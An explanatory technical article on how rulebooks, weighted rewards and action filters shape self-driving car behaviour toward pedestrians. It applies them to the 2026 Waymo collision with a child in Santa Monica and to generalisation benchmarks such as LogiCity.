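In a weighted reward, enough saved time makes up for some danger to a pedestrian, and an indifference point shows how much danger. A rulebook prevents this trade by comparing drives on the most important rule first. An action filter prevents it by removing dangerous actions before the policy chooses. Both methods can also stop a car when there is good reason to keep moving.

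### Comparing drives from the top rule down

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, used to define how its cars should behave. Each rule gives every possible drive a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above it. For harm to people, the paper suggests the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone can still lower its score by braking.

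If the rules form a single list, the drive with the lower score on the top rule ranks higher, whatever its other scores. The next rule matters only if the drives tie exactly. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. A rulebook ranks drives without ruling any out, because sometimes every option breaks a rule and the car still has to take the least bad one.

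The production code at nuTonomy had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic laws in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They ranked human safety highest and considered nearly all the other priorities open to discussion.

The order of the rules can have uncomfortable consequences. In one planning test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the other lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above the rest, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which made the impact faster but avoided a collision that was its fault. The test had no pedestrians, but a similar order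 could give less protection to someone who crosses illegally than to someone on a crosswalk.

### Two ways past a pedestrian

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, used a pedestrian rule in which the required clearance grows with the car's speed:

$$d \ge d_1 + \eta_1 v$$

Suppose $d_1$ is 0.5 metres and $\eta_1$ is 0.1 seconds. A pedestrian stands at the edge of a narrow road, and the car can pass with 1.2 metres of clearance. A brisk drive covers the last 40 metres at 10 m/s, and a slow drive at 5 m/s. The total in the last column is ten points per metre of missing clearance plus one point per second, so lower is better.

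| | Required clearance | Shortfall | Time | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 4 s | 7 |
| Slow | 1.0 m | 0 m | 8 s | 8 |

The weighted sum ranks the brisk drive first because the four seconds it saves outweigh 30 centimetres of missing clearance. A rulebook that puts clearance above time ranks the slow drive first, even if it takes an hour.

The weighted reward agrees with the rulebook only if the clearance weight exceeds the extra time divided by the shortfall, which is 4/0.3, or about 13.3. But a drive at 7.1 m/s falls short by one centimetre and takes 5.6 seconds, and ranking the slow drive above it requires a weight of about 237. The required weight grows as the faster drive's speed approaches 7 m/s, where the shortfall disappears. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that, in general, no finite weights reproduce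 a strict order for every pair of options.

But a policy only has to find the best drive, not rank every pair correctly. Under this rulebook, the best drive is the fastest one that keeps enough clearance, which passes at 7 m/s and takes 5.7 seconds. With a weight of 10, its total is 5.7, lower than either drive in the table, and any weight above about 8.2 gives it the lowest total of any speed. So a modest weight can produce the right behaviour even though it misranks some alternatives.

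This depends on the shape of the penalty. If the weighted sum used the square of the shortfall, the first few centimetres of shortfall would add almost nothing to the penalty. With a weight of 10, the best speed in the example would then be 9.3 m/s. A weight of 1,000 would lower it to about 7.04 m/s, but no finite weight would lower it to exactly 7 m/s.

### A rulebook inside a reward

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, turned a rulebook into a reward. Their test case was a car whose lane is blocked, so that it has to cross a solid line to continue. German traffic rules normally forbid this but make an exception for a blocked lane. The rule part of the reward is

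$$r_{\text{rules}} = \sum_i \Big(\prod_{j\,\succeq\, i}\rho_j\Big)\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is −1 if the planned trajectory breaks rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a scaling factor. The product runs over the hierarchy coefficients $\rho_j$ from the top level down to the rule's own level. Avoiding collisions has a coefficient of 1, and staying in the lane and staying on the road each have 0.1. A third level with another coefficient of 0.1 would make the product 0.01.

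In the pedestrian example, coefficients of 1 for clearance and 0.1 for time are equivalent to a clearance weight of 10, so the brisk drive would still rank first. The time coefficient would have to be below 0.075 to reverse the order.

All the coefficients are normally 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, the reward switches to the lower values, which cut the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth. Like the soft-logic reward, it changes its weights with the scene. The obstacle's position comes from the simulator rather than from the car's own vision.

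Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 blocked-lane scenarios in CARLA, each with an 80-metre route, and used 800 for training. The learner received a top-down view of the street. The biggest improvement came from letting it choose whole trajectories instead of single steering and throttle commands. Adding the rulebook improved performance further, but had no clear effect without this change. Even the best policy left some scenarios incomplete, usually because it returned to its lane too early.

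Bogdoll and colleagues compared changing coefficients with coefficients all fixed at 1, using the same trajectories. The changing coefficients did better, but the researchers apparently trained only one model per variant. Constant coefficients of 0.1 for the lane and road rules might also have done well, since every scenario after the introductory training had a blocked lane. Asodia and colleagues did not include a constant-weight comparison when they tested the soft-logic reward.

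Finite coefficients can enforce a strict order among rules with yes-or-no scores if the lower penalties can't add up to more than the higher one. Bogdoll and colleagues, however, multiply the lane penalty by the distance travelled, so a car that stayed out of its lane for all 80 metres would lose eight points at a coefficient of 0.1, before scaling. The scaling factor for a collision would have to be more than eight times the lane factor to keep the collision worse. The 60 points for finishing in the right lane are outside the hierarchy, so the rulebook doesn't rank them against a collision.

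A simpler approximation is to make the collision penalty very large. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this in its reward for fast driving, aiming to make collision avoidance outweigh every other objective. It also penalises unnecessary stops, because a large enough collision penalty may otherwise produce a policy that hardly drives.

### When the top rule never ties

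Strict priority becomes harder to defend once the car has to estimate risks. Suppose one way past a pedestrian has an estimated collision probability of 0.0010 per cent, and another has 0.0011 per cent but saves a minute. A strict order always selects the first. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the lower-ranked rules would almost never affect the choice, and staying parked would usually rank above driving.

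Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, warn that strict priority can keep a car stationary for a negligible gain in clearance. They also criticise the reward of Bogdoll and colleagues for collapsing the rulebook into a single number. Their own learner estimates each objective separately and predicts a range of possible outcomes rather than an average. At each priority level, it keeps the actions that no other action beats by more than a set tolerance, then compares those on the next objective. They report that it had a higher success rate and fewer collisions in CARLA than two learners that used a single reward.

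The tolerance brings back a small trade-off. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, a drive with a shortfall of 4 centimetres can be chosen over a slower one with no shortfall. The result can also depend on which other options are available. Suppose three drives have shortfalls of 0, 4 and 8 centimetres, and the ones that pass closer are faster. The third drive is more than 5 centimetres worse than the first, so it is ruled out and the second is chosen. If a cyclist blocks the first drive, the third is within tolerance of the second, so it is chosen instead and the car passes closer to the pedestrian.

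Engineers sometimes disagree with the result of their own ranking. In one scenario from Xiao and colleagues, a pedestrian gets out of a parked vehicle, and the planner stops the car behind that vehicle. Stopping breaks only the minimum-speed rule, the lowest in the ranking, so it ranks as better than leaving the lane to drive around. Xiao and colleagues considered the stop possibly undesirable and relaxed the higher-ranked rule about staying in the lane, after which the car drove around the parked vehicle.

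Solving a ranked problem level by level can also fail for technical reasons. Penlington and colleagues compared this approach with a weighted sum in which the lower rules' weights shrink towards zero, so that those rules can still guide the early search. They used recorded Waymo traffic, with other vehicles replaying their original movements. The two methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. The level-by-level planner's violations occurred in a few scenarios, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

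In 15 versions of a scenario where a vehicle cuts in and brakes, the planner with shrinking weights did better than the level-by-level planner under the rule ranking in 13. The level-by-level planner stayed stuck behind traffic in all 15. But the planner with shrinking weights had a higher average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, at 0.0038 compared with 0.00006.

The right order may also vary with the situation, so *ScenicRules* (2026) treats the hierarchy of its groups of driving rules only as a baseline. Its algorithm swaps groups in the hierarchy to match which recorded drives people prefer. With a ranking, a designer doesn't have to choose a weight for each rule but still has to decide when one rule should override another.

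### Blocking unsafe lane changes

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) uses written rules to filter a driving policy's actions on a simulated German motorway. The policy can keep its lane, move left or move right. At each step, a program in the logic language Prolog receives the position, speed and lane of the surrounding vehicles. It allows a move left or right only if there is a lane on that side and no vehicle occupies the space.

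For example, if a truck is beside the car on the left and the right lane is empty, the filter lets the car keep its lane or move right. The policy then takes the action with the higher estimated future reward. The filter always allows the car to keep its lane, because separate rules control its speed and slow it behind other vehicles, so the policy always has at least one action to choose from.

Sharifi and colleagues trained one policy with the filter and one without it, for 1,500 drives each. The filtered policy had no collisions in training and settled after about 500 drives, compared with about 970 for the other. They then switched the filter off and tested both policies for 50 drives in each direction.

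| | Trained without filter | Trained with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right: lane changes | 204 | 43 |
| Left to right: collisions | 14 | 2 |
| Right to left: lane changes | 115 | 38 |
| Right to left: collisions | 5 | 3 |
| Right to left: off the road | 33 | 0 |

The filtered policy had far fewer collisions, but it also changed lanes far less. Counting lane changes in both directions, there were 19 collisions in 319 changes without the filter and 5 in 81 with it, about 6 per cent in both cases. The filtered policy seems to have learned to change lanes less often, rather than to choose safer moments. The comparison is rough because in some collisions a recorded vehicle, which couldn't react to the new car, drove into it from behind. Many of the unfiltered drives may also have ended early because the car left the road.

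These tests show how a policy trained with a filter drives once the filter is off, so they don't measure how safely a car drives with the filter on. They also include no pedestrians. The preprint claimed that the method generalises better to new driving scenarios. The journal version, *Toward Safe Autonomous Highway Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2026), narrowed the claim to new highway scenarios.

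### The same filter at a crosswalk

A filter that protects pedestrians would have to control speed, which the motorway policy never did. Its rules could remove every action except braking when someone is on the crosswalk ahead. Braking would then replace keeping the lane as the action that is always available. But if the filter waits until someone steps out just ahead of the car, even full braking may come too late.

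The filter would therefore need to limit the car's speed before anyone appears. If the car reacts after $t$ seconds and brakes at $a$ m/s², it can stop within a distance $d$ only if

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the highest permitted speed is 12.8 m/s at 20 metres from a hidden crosswalk, 8.4 m/s at 10 metres, 2.7 m/s at 2 metres and zero at the crosswalk's edge. If the filter assumes that someone could step out at any moment, the car can never pass a van that blocks its view. To avoid this, the designer could let the car creep forward until it sees behind the van, or assume a maximum speed for pedestrians, which a fast child might exceed.

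The filter would also need to treat missing information differently. In the motorway rules, the space ahead counts as free unless the program can prove that it is busy. This works with drone recordings, which show every vehicle. At a crosswalk, the filter would treat a pedestrian hidden behind a van as absent, as the soft-logic rules do, and would allow the car to accelerate. A safer rule would require evidence that the whole crosswalk is visible and empty.

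### After training ends

A filter checks every decision while the car is driving, so a corrected rule takes effect immediately, whereas the soft-logic policy would need retraining. This is a large advantage if the rule's conditions are easy to detect, as with a person standing on an open crosswalk.

But a reward can use the simulator's perfect information during training, while a filter must rely on what the car detects on the street. If the policy and the filter use the same camera and segmentation network, neither will detect a pedestrian the network misses. A filter with its own sensor, such as radar, would not repeat all of the camera's mistakes.

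False detections cause the opposite problem, needless braking. At ten decisions a second, a network that detects a nonexistent pedestrian in one image out of a thousand would make the car brake needlessly every 100 seconds on average. Waiting for three detections in a row would prevent most of these stops, but it would also delay a justified stop by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 2.8 metres. A brief false detection during training does much less damage to a policy, because many correct examples outweigh it.

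Filters can also leave the car with no permitted action. If one rule forbids stopping inside a junction and another forbids entering an occupied crosswalk, a car in the junction with an occupied crosswalk just ahead has to break one of them. A rulebook still gives the car a best action by ranking the two rules, and a weighted sum does so by comparing their penalties.

Weights also let the car respond to the size of a risk. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone is behind the van, slowing slightly may be reasonable, whereas a 60 per cent chance justifies stopping. A weighted reward can produce both responses and those in between. A filter has to set a threshold, and a strict ranking would make the car accept any delay to reduce even the 2 per cent risk.

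Some weighted rewards use this freedom poorly. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores of all the rules that apply to a scene. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and four rules apply, completely failing to yield to a pedestrian lowers the average by a quarter of a point, the same as completely failing any other rule. If eight rules apply, it lowers the average by an eighth of a point. An average is easy to compute, but it makes the penalty for failing to yield depend on how many unrelated rules apply.

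For the hidden crossing, a sensible design would combine weights that teach the policy to slow down beside the van with a filter that stops it accelerating towards a visible pedestrian. The policy should lose points whenever the filter intervenes during training. Otherwise it could learn to approach at full speed and rely on the filter to brake, and the filter may not detect the pedestrian in time.

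## Checking the rules against a real collision with a child

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was running across a street near a school in Santa Monica, California. She came out from behind a large SUV, away from any crosswalk. The car braked from about 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to under 6 mph before it hit her, and she had minor injuries.

Neither Waymo nor the investigators have published anything about the collision that links the car's software to the rewards discussed here. Waymo describes that software only in general terms. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that it uses fast- and slow-thinking AI to predict what other road users will do. The scene is still a useful test of written rules because nobody designed it to suit them.

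### What happened on 24th Street

The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary page from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The car had dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queueing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran between it and the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path.

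The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator, gave a slightly different account when it opened its own investigation on 28 January. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked and mentions other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's account came later and draws on video from the school and the car.

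The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a car leaving the zone at the 15 mph limit could reach 17 mph by the point of impact with a gentle acceleration of about 0.8 m/s².

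NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. It asked how Waymo's cars detect school zones and groups of children, but the published copy of Waymo's reply contains only the questions, not the answers. In March, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome.

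### The human driver who also arrives at 17 mph

Waymo claims in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It attributes the figure to an unnamed peer-reviewed model.

Waymo's researchers published one such model, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, applied it to 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the modelled human prevented 10. In a 2022 version of the study, Scanlon and colleagues say that the modelled human starts each conflict at the speed the Waymo car had chosen. The comparison therefore covers emergency braking and swerving, but not what they call conflict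 avoidance, which includes slowing down for hidden areas. If the 14 mph figure comes from NIEON, the attentive human in that estimate also drove past the queue at 17 mph.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objected to this in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

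Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slower approach would have helped. Under steady braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a difference of $17^2-6^2=253$. A car braking equally hard from the same point at 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped just as it reached the girl.

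The modelled human reacts later and so travels farther before braking. That extra distance shrinks in proportion to the approach speed $v$. If the human brakes as hard as the Waymo car did, they stop in time when

$$v^2 + v\,\frac{14^2-6^2}{17} \le 17^2-6^2$$

which gives a speed of just under 12 mph. A person with ordinary reflexes who passed the queue at that speed would have avoided the collision, unlike the faster-reacting Waymo car at 17 mph. The published speeds are rounded, so these results could be off by about 1 mph. The calculation also assumes that the girl appears when the car is at the same point, whereas a slower car might have been farther back.

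In June, Waymo (2026) announced ReD, a newer model of a competent driver that it says can also anticipate risks before a conflict begins. Running ReD on the approach to this queue would test the choice of 17 mph, though the announcement doesn't mention Santa Monica.

### The rules, second by second

If the car braked at a steady 6 m/s² as soon as the girl became visible, she appeared about 0.8 seconds before contact, when the car was 4 metres from her path. The table shows the rules applied to this approach, with the values assumed in earlier sections and no crosswalk in view. It lists the soft-logic weights for speed first, then safety.

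| Before contact | Distance | Scene | Soft-logic weights | Risk-factor switch | Duty to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 13 m | Queue on the left, own lane empty | 0.33 / 0 | Off | None |
| 1 s | 6 m | The same | 0.33 / 0 | Off | None |
| 0.8 s | 4 m | Girl emerges | 0.33 / 0 | On | Too late to obey |
| 0.4 s | 1.5 m | Girl in front of the car | 0 to 0.33 / 0.32 | On | Too late to obey |

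The table shows what the reward would favour if a training scene looked like this one.

Until the girl appears, the soft-logic rules treat 24th Street as an open road because there is no crosswalk and the car's lane is empty. The open-road rule therefore sets the speed weight to a third. The hidden-crosswalk rule can't fire because there is no crosswalk for the Suburban to hide, however confidently the network detects the Suburban. Other children on the sidewalk don't activate a safety rule either, so the immediate reward is highest at full speed.

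Even when she emerges, the safety weight may stay at zero for a moment, because the pedestrian-ahead rule applies only in the centre strip of the image. For a camera with a 90-degree view mounted 1.5 metres behind the bumper, this strip extends about 1.9 metres to either side at that distance. A child just coming past the Suburban could still be in the left strip.

When she reaches the centre strip, the safety weight rises only to 0.32, because it is an average over three safety rules and the other two require a crosswalk. The speed weight may stay at 0.33 if the program still counts a lane with a pedestrian in it as empty. The next table adds an invented crosswalk that the queue partly hides.

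| Scene | Before she appears | In front of the car |
|---|---|---|
| No crosswalk in view | 0.33 / 0 | 0 to 0.33 / 0.32 |
| Hidden crosswalk farther along, girl not on it | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.63 |
| Girl on the hidden crosswalk | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0 / 0.95 |

The child is in the same danger in all three scenes, but a marked crosswalk triples the safety weight. The weight also multiplies the collision penalty, so in training a policy would receive about a third of the penalty for hitting her away from the crosswalk.

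The risk-factor switch handles the visible girl better. Its pedestrian factor depends on whether she is on the road, with or without a crosswalk. Once she is, the total risk reaches 1 and the safety part gets its full weight. Before that, other children on the sidewalk contribute only 0.2. Asodia and colleagues kept this factor low so that the policy wouldn't drive too cautiously, which is reasonable on most streets but less so outside a school at 8:30. The history factor wouldn't help if any other pedestrian stayed in view. Even with the partly hidden crosswalk, the switch would narrowly stay off, as it did beside the van in the earlier example.

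A duty to yield only at crosswalks would not have applied here. A broader rule could require the car to stay at least a metre short of anyone who enters its lane. Under that rule, the car had about 3.2 metres in which to stop when the girl appeared, but it needed 4.8. To obey, it would have had to arrive at 14 mph or less. A penalty for breaking the rule could teach a policy to slow down that much, provided training includes children who run out between vehicles.

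### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an other object, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It was also not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who was looking at her phone.

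Unlike the girl in Santa Monica, Herzberg was detectable in time for the car to stop. Asodia and colleagues' pedestrian-ahead rule doesn't require a crosswalk, so it could cover her, but only if the network labels her a pedestrian. If it labels her a bicycle, the safety weight stays at zero. A rule about any object moving into the car's lane would not depend on the label, but it would make the car sometimes brake for things like windblown rubbish.

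### Two more rules and their cost

The rules need only a small change to cover visible pedestrians away from crosswalks. Tripling the coefficient of the pedestrian-ahead rule would raise the safety weight in the girl's case from 0.32 to 0.96 without slowing the car on empty streets.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to protect. Raising the safety weight presumably does nothing while nobody is in view, so a new rule needs its own penalty for speed, such as

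$$r_{\text{caution}} = -\kappa\,\hat\tau\,\max(0,\; v-v_{\text{cap}})$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the confidence that the rule applies, $v_{\text{cap}}$ is the highest speed without a penalty, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. With the constants assumed earlier and a confidence of 0.9, $\kappa$ has to exceed about 0.07 before slowing down scores better than driving on.

One rule could be "within 100 metres of a school zone, at drop-off or pick-up time, stay below 15 mph". The 100 metres matter because a rule that ended at the sign would have stopped applying about 12 metres before the collision. Checking the condition requires a map and a clock, which the soft-logic system does not include.

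The other rule could be "if a stopped vehicle beside the car's lane hides the space behind it, stay below 12 mph until past it". If the NTSB is right about the queue, the Suburban was standing in the opposite traffic lane, so a rule about "a large vehicle near the kerb", which someone picturing a parked van might naturally write, would have missed it.

If a designer instead added these two new rules for protecting children near schools to the safety average, the formula would divide by five. The weight for a visible pedestrian away from a crosswalk would fall from 0.32 to 0.19 on any street where neither rule applied. Children on those streets would be less protected unless the designer also raised the other coefficients.

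Driving more slowly adds travel time, mostly on streets where nobody is about to run out. The table extends the braking calculation to other approach speeds, and its last column shows the extra time per kilometre compared with 25 mph.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, Waymo car | Impact speed, modelled human | Extra time per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph | 0 s |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph | 22 s |
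| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 42 s |
| 15 mph | 0 | 11 mph | 60 s |
| 12 mph | 0 | 2 mph | 97 s |

The school rule would apply only at certain hours and would add about 25 seconds over 400 metres, including slowing down and speeding up. Passing a queue of five vehicles at 12 mph instead of 25 would add about 5 seconds. Suppose a child runs out from one such queue in 10,000, a rate invented for this example. The car would then be delayed by a total of about 14 hours at harmless queues for every child who ran out. Many people would accept that outside a school, where children are more common. On a street lined with parked vehicles, though, the second rule would apply almost continuously, and driving the whole street at 12 mph would be hard to defend.

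A compromise would apply the 12 mph cap only when both conditions hold, and a 20 mph cap beside parked vehicles otherwise. The 12 mph cap would then have applied on 24th Street that morning. But on an ordinary street during the school holidays, a child who ran out at the same distance would be hit at about 12 mph, even if the car reacted as Waymo's did.

Slowing early may also reduce sudden braking, which can lead to rear-end crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Phoenix crash in which a Waymo braked after a dog entered the road and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

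Writing a rule also doesn't ensure the car will follow it. Waymo released a software fix after some of its cars passed school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA later found that most of the violations happened after Waymo said every affected car had the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

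## Tests on new places and new pedestrians

Even if the school and queue rules proposed for 24th Street were right for every school in California, a policy trained under them could still drive badly outside another school. How badly depends on what has changed since training. Changes in the street, the light or the people crossing can each make a different part of the system fail.

### Four kinds of change

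| What is new | Perception | Rules | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Unfamiliar road markings | Distances and image strips may not fit the road | Cues from the training road no longer work |
| Appearance (weather, light, camera) | Missed and false detections | Correct rules get wrong predicates | Image features look unfamiliar |
| Pedestrian behaviour | Usually unaffected | No predicate for speed or direction | May brake or set off at the wrong moment |
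| Situation that no rule covers | May lack a label | No safety rule holds | Had little reason to learn caution |

The pedestrian-ahead rule can fail in a new place with bends, because it applies only to people in the centre third of the image. If the camera has a 90-degree view, someone standing in the car's lane 30 metres ahead along a curve with a 40-metre radius would appear in a side third. Away from a crosswalk, no safety rule would apply until the car was within about 26 metres of the person.

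A policy can handle new pedestrian behaviour badly even if the labels are perfect. Suppose someone steps out, sees the car, retreats to the kerb and tries again. While they are on the crosswalk, the predicates have the same values as for someone who keeps walking. A policy trained only with people who kept walking may set off as soon as the crosswalk clears, just as the person steps out again.

### Why a general rule can produce a narrow policy

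"If a vehicle hides a crosswalk, prioritise safety" makes sense in any town, and a program can compute the resulting weights for any image. Training, however, looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average return over the scenes that occur in training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{training scenes}}\,[G]$$

The policy's behavior in other scenes doesn't affect $J$, so training never corrects it directly. That behavior depends on how the network generalizes from what it learned.

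Suppose every training episode has a van beside a zebra crossing 80 metres from the start. The policy could learn to slow down for vans, for zebra stripes, or for the look of the buildings at 80 metres. All three habits earn the same reward on that road. On a street where a bus hides the crossing, only slowing for stripes has much chance of working, and only if enough stripes remain visible. The reward can't favour the right habit until training includes scenes where the three habits lead to different behaviour.

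With a general rule, the designer can add buses, bends and new towns to training without writing a new reward for each, provided the predicates are still correct in those scenes. This is probably the best argument that rules aid generalisation, but it only applies if the designer varies the training scenes.

### What the soft-logic tests varied

Asodia and colleagues varied the traffic density, the level of occlusion and whether the pedestrian was briefly visible before disappearing behind the vehicle. In their experimental setup, they don't identify any town, weather or set of real images held out from training, or specify which traffic densities the policy trained on. If it trained only in light traffic, the results in dense traffic show some ability to cope with new conditions, but if it trained on all three densities, they show how well it learned a familiar task.

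The symbols in the scene vector are also suited to this one scenario. Asodia and colleagues chose six classes for their relevance to a hidden crossing. They did not include a class for cyclists, but they note that a designer can add more classes.

The earlier offline paper by Asodia and colleagues used almost the same crossing, so the group has developed two rewards and two kinds of policy input on one type of road. Some of the improvement between the papers may come from choices that happen to suit that road. By contrast, Fu and colleagues, who trained on traffic-law duties, evaluated their policy on three outside datasets.

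### New mixtures of road users in LogiCity

*LogiCity* (2024) directly tested whether learners cope with new combinations of road users when the rules stay the same. It simulates a city on a grid, where cars, buses, ambulances and pedestrians follow rules in first-order logic, which uses predicates and variables, as the driving rules do. One rule makes a bus stop if a pedestrian is next to it on the right. A solver works out what the rules require of each agent at every step.

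The learner controls one agent, which can stop or move at slow, normal or fast speed. It isn't given the rules, but it receives the true predicates about up to five agents in view, so it makes no perception errors. It loses points for breaking a rule or wasting time. The training agents cover every concept in the rules, but the test uses different and more complex mixtures of agents. For example, a learner might train with an ambulance and a pedestrian, then with a police car and a pedestrian, and meet the ambulance and the police car together only in the test.

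The table gives the percentage of 100 test drives that reached the destination in reasonable time without breaking a rule. The rules become more complex from left to right.

| Driver | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that follows the rules | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deep Q-network with a neural logic machine | 53 | 47 | 29 | 15 |
| Ordinary deep Q-network | 35 | 42 | 9 | 7 |
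| PPO | 33 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Random actions | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A deep Q-network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. The ordinary version receives the predicates as one long list, in which "agent 2 is an ambulance" and "agent 4 is an ambulance" are unrelated entries. A neural logic machine applies the same learned operations to every agent, so what it learns about one ambulance applies to others. Its 20-point lead on the hard level is too large to be due to chance in the test drives, but its 5-point lead on the medium level could be due to chance. The paper reports variation over repeated training runs only for its experiments on learning new rules.

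PPO, the algorithm behind the soft-logic policy, did badly even though its reward penalised violations of rules that applied in every test drive. This may be partly because it never learned the task well. *LogiCity* attributes the poor results of PPO and a similar algorithm to the high variation between training episodes. But a separate comparison of training and test mixtures found significant drops in performance for the trained models, though the drops were smaller for methods that build logic into the network.

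Programs that searched for explicit rules learned from 100 drives by the rule-following program. Two of them succeeded in every easy test, but on the medium level one ran out of time before finding any rules and the other succeeded in only 25 per cent of drives. An explicit rule works on new mixtures if the program finds the right one, but finding it gets much harder as the rules grow.

In a second task, a network received images instead of the true predicates and had to predict what each agent should do. Two-step versions learned readable predicates as an intermediate step, while direct versions learned the actions straight from the images. On the harder level, the two-step versions recognised 48 to 63 per cent of the situations that required stopping, and the direct versions recognised at least 99 per cent. The direct versions also did better on a measure that gives more weight to rare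 actions. *LogiCity* attributes this to the two-step versions being more sensitive to perceptual noise. That should worry anyone who computes rewards from predicates, although the soft-logic policy also receives ordinary image features and so doesn't rely on symbols alone.

On the harder level of this task, training on random mixtures of agents instead of one fixed mixture improved the weighted measure for every version, in the best case from 0.40 to 0.54.

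*LogiCity* also gives an idea of how much new data a model needs to handle a situation that had no rule. A neural logic machine trained on the easy rules needed 30 per cent of the medium-level data to reach its best result there. In the image task, the neural logic machine needed about half of the new data, while a graph neural network fell short even with all of it. Teaching a policy a new rule may therefore take longer than adding the rule to a rule base.

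The city in *LogiCity* is much simpler than a real street. No agent has to estimate a braking distance, every other agent follows the rules, and the same situation always develops in the same way. Asodia and colleagues cite *LogiCity* as a sign of growing interest in symbolic reasoning for driving, but they did not separate training and test mixtures as it does.

### Pedestrians who respond to the car

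Pedestrians in *LogiCity* obey the rules, and those in CARLA follow simple scripts. CARLA's standard pedestrian doesn't judge whether an approaching car leaves enough time to cross.

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) replaced it with COMMOTIONS, a model with imperfect vision and human-like decisions about when to cross. Its settings vary between simulated people, and the same person doesn't always make the same choice. They tested both pedestrian models against CARLA's own rule-based car and against Autoware, an open-source driving system with its own perception, planning and control. The car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. They ran each combination 20 times.

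CARLA's scripted pedestrian had several collisions, mostly when it appeared 10 or 14 seconds ahead of the car. The human-like pedestrian had none with either CARLA's car or Autoware. It crossed first in about 10 per cent of runs at 6 seconds and in nearly all runs at 18 seconds, which matches what studies of real pedestrians suggest. The scripted pedestrian showed no clear trend. When the scripted pedestrian was 6 seconds away, CARLA's car braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in more than 80 per cent of runs. With the human-like pedestrian, the figure stayed below 20 per cent at every distance, and Autoware hardly ever braked that hard.

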